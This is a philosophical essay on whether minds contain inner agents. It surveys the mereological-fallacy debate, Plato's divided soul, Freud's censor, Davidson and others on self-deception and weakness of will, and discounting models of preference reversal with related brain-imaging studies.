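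Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, separates this objection from the regress of little men, as Drayson does. Making the inner agents stupider may stop the regress, but it doesn't answer Bennett and Hacker, who would object as much to a clerk who adds one column of digits as to one who could multiply. Even if a theory about such clerks predicted every mistake a woman made in her sums, Bennett and Hacker could say that the predictions came from the circuit diagram and that the talk of clerks was still nonsense.

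Kenny, Bennett and Hacker concede that the mistake isn't strictly a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and "her brain believes it" isn't an argument. They worry about the bad arguments it leads to. For example, someone might reason that anyone who believes a door is open has a reason to walk through it, that part of Ann's brain believes the door is open, and that this part therefore has a reason to walk through it.

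### Half a belief

Dennett agreed that nobody should attribute fully fledged beliefs to part of a brain. But he said it was a surprising empirical fact that parts of brains do things very like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions, and that this likeness justified extending those words to them. He suggested that part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead, just as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor.

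Bennett and Hacker accept what Dennett says about the child who says "Daddy is a doctor" and, if someone asks where the doctor is, points to her father's office. She passes some of the usual tests for having the belief and fails others. Part of a brain, they reply, passes none of them. They add that a brain is at least as much like an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They are joking, but any two things are alike in some way, so Dennett does need to say which likeness matters.

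He could say that it is the use of information. If some state of the visual system changes when the door opens or closes, and helps to steer Ann's legs, it does a small part of what her belief about the door does. Bennett and Hacker don't object to scientists giving old words new uses, and Balderas Rosas points out that they accept metaphors and extensions by analogy. They even praise the physicists who modelled electricity on flowing water, because the comparison produced a testable mathematical theory. But they want to know what follows from the new use. If part of a brain sort of believes something, does that give it a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action?

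One can answer these questions in simple cases. When the planner in a theory of mental arithmetic "decides" to split 67 × 8, it follows that 60 × 8 and 7 × 8 will go to the rememberer, but not that the planner might regret the decision or that anyone could have talked it out of it. A theorist who keeps track of what follows can use the word without being misled, so Dennett has a good defence of how cognitive scientists talk. That defence doesn't help someone who thinks that part of a smoker believes, in the ordinary sense, that the corner shop is open, because a part that only sort of believes things may be just a subsystem.

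### Finding out what a word applies to

Figdor thinks Dennett conceded too much. He assumed that psychological words change their meaning when scientists apply them to parts, and she sees no reason to assume this. "Predicts", like "rotates", might mean the same thing at every scale, in which case scientists could discover that neurons literally predict. Her book chapter *The Nonsense View* (2018) argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and that neuroscientists who know about it don't accept it. Those neuroscientists could be confused without admitting it, but their rejection is relevant because Bennett and Hacker claim to describe the rules for using words, and neuroscientists are among the people who use them.

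Bennett and Hacker reply to the idea of discovery that nobody can investigate what goes on in the brain when an animal is conscious without first agreeing on what counts as showing consciousness. That seems right, but the agreement needn't be permanent. People first learned the words "male" and "female" from humans and other animals. Then in 1694 the botanist Rudolf Camerarius reported that plants deprived of pollen set no fertile seed. Botanists now call some flowers male, and they mean it literally. Flowers don't court or mate, but their pollen does a job that sperm does in animals. One could object that the botanists changed the concept, but the objection is weak if finding out about the world sometimes involves changing concepts in this way.

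This only shows that claims about parts might make sense, and they could still be false. Camerarius had evidence of what pollen does, and someone who says that a group of neurons believes something needs comparable evidence that it does what believers do. Figdor's equations for learning and choice don't describe nearly enough of what believers do. Still, it is better if "the edge detector believes there is an edge" turns out to be false rather than senseless, because then people can argue about it by looking at what edge detectors do.

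Sober reached a similar conclusion in a footnote. Dennett had said in 1978 that applying words like "see" and "want" below the level of the person was a category mistake, which is a description that couldn't apply to that kind of thing at all, such as calling Tuesday green. Sober answered that if nobody can rule out clever inner agents before looking, saying that they see and want things can't be a category mistake. If surgeons found a tiny man behind Walter's eyes watching a screen, they could truly say that the tiny man saw a bakery.

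Sober wasn't writing about Kenny, and Bennett and Hacker could agree with him about the tiny man, who is a complete living creature that looks at things and votes. The tiny man therefore passes Wittgenstein's test even though he lives in someone's head. The footnote refutes the claim that nothing inside a person could have beliefs, but not the claim that pieces of brain tissue can't have them. It also shows that the linguistic rule applies to things that don't behave, and one has to look inside a person to find out whether all her parts are like that.

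### Reasons of one's own

Another objection has less to do with the meanings of words. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, describes someone who gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. If she had thought otherwise, she would have taken a different bus. Her belief helps to predict what she does and, given where she wants to go, also shows that getting on this bus is reasonable. An account of her nerves and muscles might predict every movement without showing that her action is reasonable. Hornsby concludes that beliefs and desires belong to explanations of persons who act for reasons, and that those explanations can't be restated in terms of a person's parts.

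Hornsby relies here on John McDowell, who distinguished what enables a person to think or see from what her thinking or seeing consists in. Neuroscientists study what enables it. Hornsby is happy for them to treat subsystems as if they had beliefs, if that helps. Her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it doesn't believe anything.

Hornsby also develops an argument from Descartes about how something inside a person could act. Descartes thought that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the middle of the brain. But when someone raises her hand, her soul presumably wants the hand to move and has no interest in the gland. If the soul moves the hand directly, this is like moving a spoon across the room by thinking about it. If it moves the hand by means of the gland, it must know which movements of the gland will raise the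 hand, and nobody's soul knows that. Hornsby thinks that philosophers who replace the soul with a bit of brain face the same dilemma, because a bit of brain is also at a distance from the hand and doesn't know any anatomy either. The person has no such difficulty, because she can just move her hand. Hornsby's argument fits with Bennett and Hacker's complaint, reported in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (Schaal 2005), that neuroscientists equate the mind with the brain and yet remain largely dualists.

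The dilemma is a serious problem for any sub-agent that is supposed to operate the body from inside the skull, like Fodor's librarian with his buttons, but it may not be a problem for every sub-agent. A part made up of some brain tissue, the nerves that run from it and the hand they control might be able to "just move" its hand, as the whole person can. To rule this out, Hornsby would need a further reason to think that only whole persons have this ability.

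Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, attacks the idea of a separate personal level. He says he has never found cognitive scientists rejecting the model that best fit their data in favor of one that fit what philosophers believe about persons. He also mocks the argument that my visual cortex doesn't see the tree, *I* see it, which he calls the "argument from the italicized pronoun". He is right that the italics prove nothing, but Hornsby never thought that scientists needed her distinction to make progress. A model can fit all the data about the woman at the bus stop without showing that it made sense for her to get on. Rupert's evidence is more damaging to philosophers who use claims about persons to tell cognitive scientists what they must explain.

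Hornsby presents her view as a defence of Dennett's original distinction between personal and sub-personal explanation. Drayson thinks it is a misreading to suppose that Dennett was separating what is subject to norms from what isn't, or treating the personal level as autonomous. On her account, he distinguished explaining an event by what a person believed and wanted beforehand from explaining an ability by the person's parts, and both kinds of explanation attribute mental states. Hornsby would say that this describes the later Dennett, who had abandoned his own distinction, and Dänzer's history supports her reading of what Dennett meant in 1969. Bennett and Hacker insist that their objection is different from Dennett's distinction. In 1969 he denied that brains have pains on the ground that processes in the brain are mechanical. They note that a clock is entirely mechanical too, yet the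 clock keeps the time and its fusee (a cone-shaped pulley inside) does not. So calling a hemisphere sub-personal isn't enough to show that it lacks beliefs.

Hornsby's argument suggests that a part has beliefs only if it has reasons of its own. The smoker's walk to the shop doesn't meet this condition, because her own wants and knowledge already explain the walk. To meet it, a part of her would have to do something that made sense given what that part had learned and wanted, but little sense given what she had learned and wanted.

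### Parts that behave

Critics usually raise these objections against neuroscientists who say that a brain region decides or remembers. But some parts of larger things do behave. The cox of a rowing crew is part of the crew, and he can see a bridge ahead, work out that the boat will hit it, and steer away. Nobody thinks it's nonsense to say that he believes something. If part of a person could also perceive, infer and act, the argument from behaviour would not apply to it.

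The neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained the odd behaviour of patients with divided brains by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker replied that the cut fibres, and the way functions are divided between the hemispheres, explain part of the behaviour. They thought that nobody could yet explain more, and that attributing knowledge to a hemisphere adds nothing. That may be true, but we can't learn it from the meaning of "know". It depends on whether keeping track of what each hemisphere has seen lets us predict things that we couldn't predict from knowing about the cut fibres alone.

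They would also say that when a patient's left hand picks out a spoon, the patient reaches for it and her hemisphere doesn't. But an action can belong to both a part and a whole. When the cox steers away from the bridge, the crew also avoids it. Suppose the patient's hand passes over a fork before it stops at the spoon, while she says that she saw nothing. If a toddler searched like that, everyone would take it as evidence of what the toddler wanted. In the patient's case, it is evidence that either she or some part of her wants the spoon. We can't tell which without knowing how separate that part is from the rest of her, and we can't learn that from the rules for using "want".

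Even so, the objection rules out a good deal. If a woman's hippocampus is active whenever she remembers her dentist's appointment, this shows that she uses it to remember, not that it remembers the appointment. Nor does a map-like pattern in the brain show that anything there reads it. Neurons in the visual cortex are arranged so that points in the visual field correspond to places in the cortex. Bennett and Hacker reply that this is a mapping and not a map, because using a map requires someone who can read it and find her way by it. They compare the information scientists can get from a brain with the information in tree rings, which show a tree's age even though the tree doesn't know it. An edge detector could likewise carry information about edges without knowing anything about them.

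## Do self-deception and weakness of will call for agents within the mind?

People sometimes do things that make little sense even by their own standards. A man decides to go home after two drinks and then orders a third, although he still thinks he should go home. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. In a case of self-deception, a woman has plenty of evidence that her son is stealing from her but keeps believing he is honest because she badly wants him to be. The person's own beliefs and desires don't seem to fully explain either case. Some philosophers have therefore proposed a partition of the mind into parts that each have their own beliefs and desires.

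### The thirsty man and the corpses

In book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argued that the soul has parts. His main premise, which scholars call the Principle of Opposites, is that one thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. He considered a thirsty man who refuses a drink because he thinks it will harm him. The man is drawn towards the drink and also holds back from it, and by the principle a single thing can't do both. Plato concluded that one part of the man's soul, appetite, urges him to drink, and another part, reason, forbids it. *Plato and Tripartition of Soul* explains that reason, in this theory, both works out what is best and moves the person to do it.

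Plato's other famous case is Leontius, who noticed corpses lying near the public executioner. He wanted to look but was disgusted with himself and covered his face. After a struggle, he ran up to the corpses with his eyes wide open and bitterly told his eyes to enjoy the fine sight. Plato took this to show that anger can fight appetite, and so belongs to spirit, a third part of the soul.

Some scholars think Leontius had changed his mind about what was best by the time he looked, which would mean he wasn't weak-willed. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues against this reading because Plato treats spirit as reason's ally in this passage and only afterwards argues that the two are different. If Leontius's reason had come to favor looking while his spirit was still disgusted, the story would already have shown the difference, and Plato wouldn't have needed a further argument.

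Plato can still ask what in the thirsty man responds to the drink's wetness and what responds to its harmfulness, even if someone objects that the man simply wants the drink in one respect and refuses it in another. Plato allowed that a spinning top can be both still and moving, since its axis stays in place while its edge goes round. But the axis and the edge are different parts of the top, and wetness and harmfulness are properties of the drink, not of the man.

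It is harder for Plato to say when to stop dividing the soul. Kamtekar (2006), in *Speaking with the Same Voice as Reason*, points out that she can both want and not want the last two squares of a chocolate bar she has been eating. Both attitudes seem to belong to appetite, so either appetite has parts too or only some special kind of conflict calls for a partition. Plato allowed for more than three parts, writing that the just person binds together the three "and any others there may be in between". But if every such conflict adds a part, parts are so easy to find that finding one is no evidence of an inner agent.

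Scholars disagree about whether the parts of the soul in Plato are agents. Price (2009), in *Are Plato's soul-parts psychological subjects?*, contrasts a strong reading, on which they are subjects with minds rather like ours, with a weak reading, on which they are aspects of ourselves that tend to conflict. Plato describes them as if they were agents. They give orders, share beliefs and make war on each other, and in book IX he compares them to a many-headed beast, a lion and a human being joined together.

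Bobonich defends the strong reading. His best evidence is that Plato calls appetite money-loving because money is the easiest way to satisfy desires for food, drink and sex, so appetite must apparently be able to see money as a means to these things. Hendrik Lorenz, who denies that appetite can reason about means, suggests that people come to love money for itself because they grew up on stories that praised it. Bobonich replies that children also heard stories praising justice, but far fewer developed an appetite for it. He adds that an ex-smoker can work out an elaborate way to get cigarettes and feel a tug to take the first step, while judging that it is best not to smoke. Bobonich thinks the plan must belong to appetite, since reason is against smoking.

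Plato's theory may require that, but this isn't a reason to accept the theory. The ex-smoker can do her own planning, just as the smoker does on her way to the corner shop, unless we have already decided that one person can't both want to smoke and judge it best not to.

Kamtekar separates the claim that the soul has parts from the description of those parts as people or animals. She thinks the partition is explanatory because it traces many different motives to a few sources and accounts for differences of character. For example, spirit dominates in a man who lives for honour. But treating the sources as little people adds nothing to the explanation of behaviour. Kamtekar argues that Plato described them this way to give his readers a picture of themselves that would help them become better.

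Her argument is convincing for the thirsty man, because supposing that his thirst can talk doesn't help us understand why he refuses to drink. Julia Annas also objected that treating the parts as people reproduces the problem the parts were meant to solve. Sober showed that an inner agent can explain one man's behaviour without explaining behaviour of that kind in general, so Annas's objection doesn't rule out an agent in Leontius. But Plato wanted a general theory of inner conflict, and if appetite can have conflicting desires about chocolate, then by his own principle it will need agents inside it too.

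In a later dialogue, the *Theaetetus*, Plato raised a difficulty with the idea that one person contains several subjects. Socrates says it would be strange if our perceptions sat inside us like the Greeks in the wooden horse, with no single thing on which they all converged. Bobonich argues that Plato eventually gave up person-like parts for this sort of reason. Kamtekar doubts this, partly because conflicting beliefs and desires would then belong to one subject again, which the Principle of Opposites seemed to forbid.

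### The watchman at the door

Sigmund Freud also divided the mind into parts, one of which hid things from another. In his *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis* (1917), he compared the unconscious to a large entrance hall full of jostling impulses. The hall opens onto a smaller room, which contains consciousness. A watchman at the door, whom Freud also called the censor, inspects each impulse and turns back the ones he dislikes. Freud admitted that the picture was crude, but he thought it was close to the truth.

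Jean-Paul Sartre objected in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that Freud's censor must know which thoughts are forbidden in order to turn back only those. He pointed to patients who, as the analyst gets near the truth, resist treatment: they change the subject, make up dreams or stop coming. A patient's conscious self can't be causing the resistance, since she came to be cured and doesn't know what the analyst is about to find. Nor can the repressed impulse, which on Freud's theory is trying to get out. That leaves the censor, which must know the thought in order to avoid knowing it. Sartre concluded that Freud had only moved self-deception into the censor.

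The conclusion takes two steps, and neither is secure. The first is that a censor must understand what it stops. But a clerk with a list of banned words can hold back letters in a language he can't read. A similar list could explain why a patient becomes evasive only when someone mentions her father, but not why she would also head off questions that only someone who understood her secret would see as dangerous.

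The second step is that the censor deceives itself. A press officer who keeps a scandal from a minister knows about the scandal and has no need to hide it from himself. Freud could say the same of the censor and avoid the regress, but then the patient isn't deceiving herself, because one part of her is lying to another. Sartre also complained that psychoanalysis turns the self-deceiver into the victim of a lie she never told. She could then blame the censor if she mistreats her sister because of something she won't admit to herself.

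### The flower in the garden

In "Paradoxes of Irrationality", a 1982 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson defended a weaker version of Freud's partition. He borrowed an example from one of Freud's case histories for his own purposes. A man walking in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off, goes back and puts the branch where he found it.

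On Davidson's theory, a belief and a desire explain an action by causing it and by showing what made it reasonable from the agent's point of view. The man wanted to protect walkers and believed that moving the branch would protect them. Suppose he also thought that, all things considered, going back wasn't worth the time and trouble. His action was still intentional, because he had a reason for it, but he thought he had better reasons against it.

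Unlike Plato, Davidson didn't think that conflict alone shows that a mind has parts. People often have reasons for and against doing something, and they must bring those reasons together to weigh them. The man was irrational because he acted against his own principle that one should do what one judges best, everything considered. His desire to move the branch was a reason for going back, but it was outweighed. The desire then made him ignore the principle, although wanting to move a branch is no reason to ignore it. Davidson's simpler example is a young man who believes that he has shapely calves because he wishes he had them. His wish causes the belief but gives him no reason to think it true.

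Davidson thought such cases are hard even to describe. If we treat the young man's wish as a mere force, like a blow to the head, then his belief is only something that happened to him and not a failure of reason. If we treat it as a wish, we expect it to explain the belief by providing a reason, which it doesn't. One person's mental state, however, often causes another person's without being a reason for it. A gardener who wants a neighbour to visit grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour longs to see it and comes in. The gardener's desire caused the neighbour's, but the neighbour may never have known about it, and it wasn't his reason for anything. To solve the problem, Davidson proposed that something similar happens within one person, between parts of the mind that are partly independent of each other.

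For Davidson, each part of the mind must contain enough beliefs and desires to support one another, and must be more consistent than the whole mind. The same belief can belong to more than one part, and he denied that a part has to contain "a little agent". Some modern readers of Plato have gone further and treated Plato's parts as distinct agents. Parry, in *Choosing and Desire in Plato's Republic 4*, traces this view to the influence of Davidson's theory of action. If beliefs and desires cause actions, then a part with its own beliefs and desires looks like an agent.

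Vogel (2009), in *Fehler im Haus der Vernunft* ("Errors in the House of Reason"), argues that Davidson's parts would abolish irrationality instead of explaining it. Davidson held that we can understand people only by interpreting them as mostly consistent. An observer who follows that rule and finds two consistent networks of attitudes in one body should conclude that it contains two fairly rational people. Neither is irrational, and neither could notice that anything was wrong. The overlap between Davidson's parts helps answer this objection. The man on the tram needs only one set of beliefs about trams, hedges and the way to the park, and he can see that he is being silly. But the more the parts share, the less reason there is to think of them as two agents.

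### Three ways to divide a restaurant owner

In *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, Henden compares Davidson's account of mental parts with those of Sebastian Gardner and David Pears. Henden discusses weakness of will, but the accounts differ just as clearly over self-deception. Suppose a man named Peter owns a restaurant that is losing money. He saw the losses in January's bank statement, and since then he has put the bank's envelopes in a drawer unopened, though he opens the rest of his post. He remembers the crowded Saturdays but forgets the empty Tuesdays, and he sincerely tells his sister that business is good.

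Davidson would say that Peter believes the restaurant is failing and also believes it isn't. In "Deception and Division" (1986), he held that a person can have two contradictory beliefs without putting them together. Peter's belief that the restaurant is failing upsets him, which leads him to look for good signs until he believes it is doing well. His first belief helps to cause the second, even though it is a reason against it. On Davidson's account, a boundary between parts of the mind lies wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

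Gardner and Pears both object that dividing Peter's mind in this way merely redescribes his irrationality. We call him irrational because one of his mental states caused another without being a reason for it, and we draw a boundary between the two states on the same grounds. Henden agrees that the boundary explains nothing further, but thinks Davidson only wanted to describe what happens when part of a mind takes control. If so, we still need to know how part of Peter's mind took control.

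For Gardner, parts exist before anything goes wrong. They are lasting structures of beliefs, desires and expectations, organised around a person's goals and held together because their members support one another. Perhaps Peter has wanted since boyhood to prove to his father that he could run a business. His memories of busy Saturdays, his pride in his cooking and his plans for a second restaurant all fit with this goal and with each other. His belief that business is good fits easily with them, and they strengthen it. What he read in January doesn't fit, so it stays isolated and has less influence on him.

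Henden objects that all of a person's attitudes belong to some structure of this kind. Peter's sensible decisions come from one too, perhaps organised around his wish to pay his suppliers on time. The existence of such structures therefore doesn't explain why one prevailed over the other. Gardner could reply that they at least help predict where people will deceive themselves. Peter is likely to misjudge his restaurant and unlikely to misjudge his tennis, which he cares very little about. But this prediction depends on what matters to Peter and doesn't require the structure to be an agent.

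Pears does posit an agent. Peter has what Pears calls a cautionary belief, that it would be irrational to think business is good on such evidence. This belief would normally stop Peter from thinking so, but according to Pears, part of Peter's mind prevents it from doing that. This part wants him to believe that the restaurant is thriving, and plans how to make him believe it. It draws his attention away from the drawer, reminds him of Saturdays and invents excuses for January. It treats the rest of Peter much as one person treats another he wants to mislead.

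Of the three accounts, only this one clearly implies that Peter contains a sub-agent. Henden finds the account unclear. If the mind splits because the cautionary belief fails, the part that splits off can't have caused that failure, because it didn't exist yet. Pears could avoid this circularity by saying that the failure only reveals a part that was already there, but he would then need other evidence of what the part is and what it wants.

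The philosopher Mark Johnston also asked what such a part would get out of the deception. If the part does not share Peter's distress, it is hard to see why it would go to such trouble to spare him. We could say it wants to protect him, but the only evidence for that desire seems to be the behaviour it was meant to explain.

### Doing without the parts

Henden disagrees with Davidson about what the flower shows. The gardener's desire brings the neighbour in indirectly, through a flower that the neighbour notices. In the same way, the man's desire to move the branch gets him off the tram indirectly, by making him ignore his principle. In both cases, Henden says, other causes come between the desire and its effect, and we needn't also suppose that the two lie in different parts of a mind.

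People can play the gardener's trick on themselves, which supports him. A woman who wants to spend more time outdoors plants bulbs in October and forgets about them. In April she longs to go out and look at the flowers. Her desire in October caused the longing without being her reason for it, yet nobody would say her mind is divided. Davidson knew of similar cases. Someone may hum a tune to remember a name, although the tune is no reason to think the name is right.

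But distance can't be the whole explanation. A woman who wants to be healthy may decide to take up running, then look for a shop and then buy shoes. Her desire for health is a long way from the purchase, yet every step is rational. The man's case differs because one link in the chain, from wanting to move the branch to ignoring his principle, isn't rational. Henden's reply shows that we can describe such a link without a boundary, though neither the reply nor the boundary explains why the link occurs in some people on some occasions.

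John Heil's account of akrasia, or weakness of will, is simpler still. He considers someone who insults Wayne while judging that he had better not. Heil says the desire to insult Wayne may just be stronger than the agent's assessment of it, so it moves him even though he ranks it low. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, objects that Heil has described weakness of will without addressing the real problem. On Davidson's view, to intend an insult is to judge outright that insulting Wayne is the thing to do. That judgement contradicts the agent's view that it is better not to insult Wayne, combined with the principle that one should do what one thinks best. Amen thinks only a partition explains how one mind can hold all three without openly believing a contradiction.

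Amen's objection depends on treating an intention as a judgement. If an intention is something else, the agent doesn't contradict himself, just as a driver doesn't when he accepts the speed limit but breaks it. Amen also describes the division of the mind as a metaphor that interpreters need to make sense of the agent. So even if he is right, no part of the agent has to plan the insult on its own.

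Henden doesn't expect any one mechanism to explain every weak-willed act, and he lists several that don't require dividing the mind into parts. An attractive feature of an option may catch a person's attention and strengthen her desire without changing her opinion. For example, she may pour another glass of wine because she thinks of how calming it is. People also tend to prefer rewards that are close at hand, so their preferences can reverse as a temptation gets closer. And someone trying to give up smoking may accept a cigarette just to end the unpleasant tension of wanting it, telling herself, without quite believing it, that one won't matter.

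Johnston offered a similar explanation of self-deception. He argued that minds have tendencies that serve a purpose without anyone intending them to. He called them mental tropisms, after the way plants turn towards light. Anxious people who want something to be true tend to come to believe it, and believing it relieves their anxiety. The relief helps to explain why the tendency persists, just as a plant's need for light helps to explain why it turns. Peter keeps shutting the drawer because his anxiety falls each time he does, and no part of him has to intend to deceive him.

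Not all self-deception is comforting. Davidson mentions the jealous man who finds evidence everywhere for what he most dreads. A tendency to believe whatever relieves anxiety can't easily explain this case.

Alfred Mele's account, set out most fully in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), does better. He proposed that people typically deceive themselves when desires or emotions bias how they treat evidence, leading them to a false belief that their evidence counts against. They may look harder for facts on one side, dwell on them, or explain away the others. Mele drew on research by psychologists who think that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would harm them more. Peter would suffer terribly if he wrongly gave up his restaurant, so he demands a lot of proof that it is failing. A jealous man may feel that trusting an unfaithful wife would be worse than suspecting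 a faithful one, and so need very little proof of an affair. On this account, Peter may have taken January's losses for a bad month and never believed that the restaurant was failing.

In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda found evidence of such biases when she asked students to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among the men, whom the claim didn't threaten. Adding an inner agent that talked the coffee drinkers out of their worry would predict nothing that the bias doesn't already predict.

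### What a hidden planner would do differently

A strategic sub-agent should produce different behavior from a simple tendency to avoid anxiety when deception takes foresight. Suppose Peter's accountant says she will go through all his papers unless he sends her the March statement. Opening that envelope would upset him, but it would also keep her away from the April and May statements, which are much worse. If Peter merely tends to avoid whatever makes him anxious, he will leave the envelope shut. A sub-agent trying to protect his belief would have him open it, accepting some distress now to prevent a discovery later.

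Even this wouldn't be enough, because Peter could make the same plan himself. People sometimes knowingly arrange not to find things out. For the plan to belong to a part of him, it would have to rest on information that he can't use in his other thinking. For example, he might have once glimpsed the total for May and be unable to recall it however hard he tries, but still defend that envelope more stubbornly than the others. He would also have to keep adjusting his tactics as the danger changed, because a single learned aversion could make him avoid one envelope. Mele's biases and Johnston's tropisms don't lead us to expect hidden knowledge and flexible planning together.

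Experimenters have found something like each of these separately. In 1979 Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own. Some failed to recognise their own voice, although their skin conductance rose as it usually does when people hear themselves. Something in these listeners had apparently registered whose voice it was. But a rise in skin conductance is a single fixed response, which Freud's watchman could produce with the clerk's list of banned words, so it doesn't show that anything in the listeners had a use for the information.

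George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found something closer to a strategy in 1984. They asked students to keep an arm in painfully cold water as long as they could stand, then again after exercise. In between, they told some students that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold longer after exercising, and told others that such people can bear it for less time. The students' times tended to change in whichever direction they had heard was healthy. Most denied having tried to change their times, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

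A student who hopes for a healthy heart may find the cold a little easier to bear, or give up a little sooner, without noticing why. His own hope and what the experimenters told him, which he knew perfectly well, are enough to explain the change, even though it looks like the work of someone who fakes a medical test and hides this from the patient. The task also took only one step, so a planner could do no more in it than a simple bias could.

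Sartre's resisting patient would be better evidence for an agent within the mind if her evasions anticipated questions whose danger she couldn't see. But the analyst usually decides which of her silences and missed appointments count as evasions, and already has a theory of her secret. In a fairer test, someone who doesn't know the secret would record when she becomes evasive, and the questions would include harmless ones that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that sound harmless. If she dodged only the ones that sounded dangerous, the clerk's list would explain her resistance well enough.

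## Can behaviour show whether a chooser is one agent or several?

Economists and psychologists study preference reversal, which is related to weakness of will but easier to measure. Suppose a woman chooses 50 dollars now over 100 in three days, but chooses 100 dollars in thirteen days over 50 in ten. When the ten days are up, she wishes she had chosen the 50. Her behaviour can look like the work of two agents, a patient one who made the second choice and an impatient one who regrets it.

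The psychiatrist George Ainslie traced such reversals to the way a reward loses value with delay. On his account, a reward is worth

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *A* is its amount, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, which is much steeper than most people's but keeps the arithmetic simple. Then 50 now is worth 50, while 100 in three days is worth 100/4, or 25. With ten days added to both, the 50 is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/14, about 7.1. The two are equal when the 50 is two days away, so that is when she changes her mind.

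According to Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein, theorists used to assume that people discount delayed rewards at a constant rate. Someone who did that would never reverse her preference between two rewards because both were delayed by the same amount. Suppose each day of waiting takes a quarter off a reward's value, and she can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The 100 is worth about 42 to her now, so she takes the 50. Adding ten days to both waits shrinks both values in the same proportion, to about 2.8 for the 50 and 2.4 for the 100, so she still prefers the 50.

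### A bargain between selves

Ainslie thought of a person as a series of selves who bargain with one another. Today's self wants to take the 50 now but wants tomorrow's self to wait for the 100, and tomorrow's self will want the same arrangement with the next day's self. Each choice sets a precedent, which gives today's self a reason to wait. If she gives in today, she has reason to expect that she'll give in tomorrow as well. Suppose she gets the same offer every day for thirty days and believes that today's choice will settle all of them. Thirty payments of 50 starting now are worth about 200 to her, and thirty payments of 100, each three days later, are worth about 226. So she waits, although she would have taken the 50 if she had considered only today's choice.

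The planner-doer model, which the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981, divides a person into a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a succession of doers, who each care only about the present. The planner manages the doers much as a firm's owner manages employees, by giving them rules or changing their incentives. The model is meant to explain why people used to put money into Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid little interest and kept the money out of reach until December.

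But one woman with one discount function would make all these choices. Ten days ahead, she values the 100 at 7.1 and the 50 at 4.5. If she knows that she will take the 50 when the time comes, she has a reason to give up something now to make it unavailable, just as Schelling's patient ties on his mittens at bedtime. The sums for the thirty offers also came from a single formula. Beyond that, she only has to believe that today's choice is a good guide to tomorrow's, and one person can believe that about herself.

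A chooser may not need to understand her own impatience to guard against it. In 1974 Ainslie gave pigeons a choice between a little food immediately and more food later, and most of them nearly always took the immediate food. He then let them peck a different key beforehand that prevented the immediate offer from appearing. Three of his ten pigeons pecked it consistently. Few people would conclude that those three birds contained a planner that the other seven lacked.

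Ainslie's selves also differ from the parts of a composite mind because they exist one after another. Monday's self and Thursday's self may want different things even if there is only one agent on each day. The planner and the current doer exist at the same time, so the planner-doer model comes closer to positing sub-agents. But the evidence for them is the same choices that the single function already predicts.

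Mathematically, the same choices can be described as coming from one agent or several. Economists often replace Ainslie's curve with a simpler one, on which a reward of value *u* is worth *u* today and βδ^*t* × *u* after a delay of *t*. Here δ is a constant discount factor, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the value of every delayed reward. This can be read as one person's slightly odd valuation, but it is also exactly the sum of two valuations, one with weight 1 − β that counts only today's rewards, and one with weight β that discounts at a constant rate. For today's rewards the two weights add up to 1, and for later rewards only the second valuation contributes. Ainslie's own curve is likewise a weighted average of infinitely many constant-rate discounters, since 1/(1 + *D*) is the integral of e^(−*r*) × e^(−*rD*) over all rates *r* from zero up. This does not prove that an impatient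 person contains infinitely many agents.

### Looking inside

If people's choices can't show whether they contain one valuer or two, perhaps brain scans can. In 2004 Samuel McClure and three colleagues scanned fourteen people while they chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from the day of the experiment to six weeks later, with at least two weeks between options. The researchers paid out one of each person's choices, picked at random. In some pairs, the earlier sum was available on the day of the experiment.

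Several regions that respond to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was money today. Regions at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, which people use in planning and calculation, were active whatever the delay. When one option was money today, these planning regions were more active than the reward regions if people chose to wait, but not if they took the early money. McClure's team took this to mean that two systems compete, an impatient one corresponding to β and a patient one corresponding to δ. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people who chose between squirts of juice or water delivered minutes apart.

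The first result could also come from a single system that tracks value. People prefer money today to money in two weeks, so a pair that includes money today is usually worth more to them, and such a system would be more active for those pairs. The 2004 team tried to rule this out by subtracting the effect of value, but they calculated value by assuming that people discount at a constant rate, which they estimated at 7.5 per cent a week. If people put an extra premium on immediate money, as preference reversals suggest, that calculation leaves the premium out, and its effect could look like a separate system in the scans.

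Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the single-system reading in 2007. They offered people a choice between 20 dollars immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. Because the immediate option never changed, any change in brain activity between trials had to come from the delayed one. They used each person's choices to work out how much that person valued each delayed sum. *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* reports that activity in several regions, particularly the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, followed these personal values. These were among the regions that McClure's team had assigned to the impatient system, yet they responded to money that was months away. In a later experiment, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these regions didn't depend on whether an immediate reward was available.

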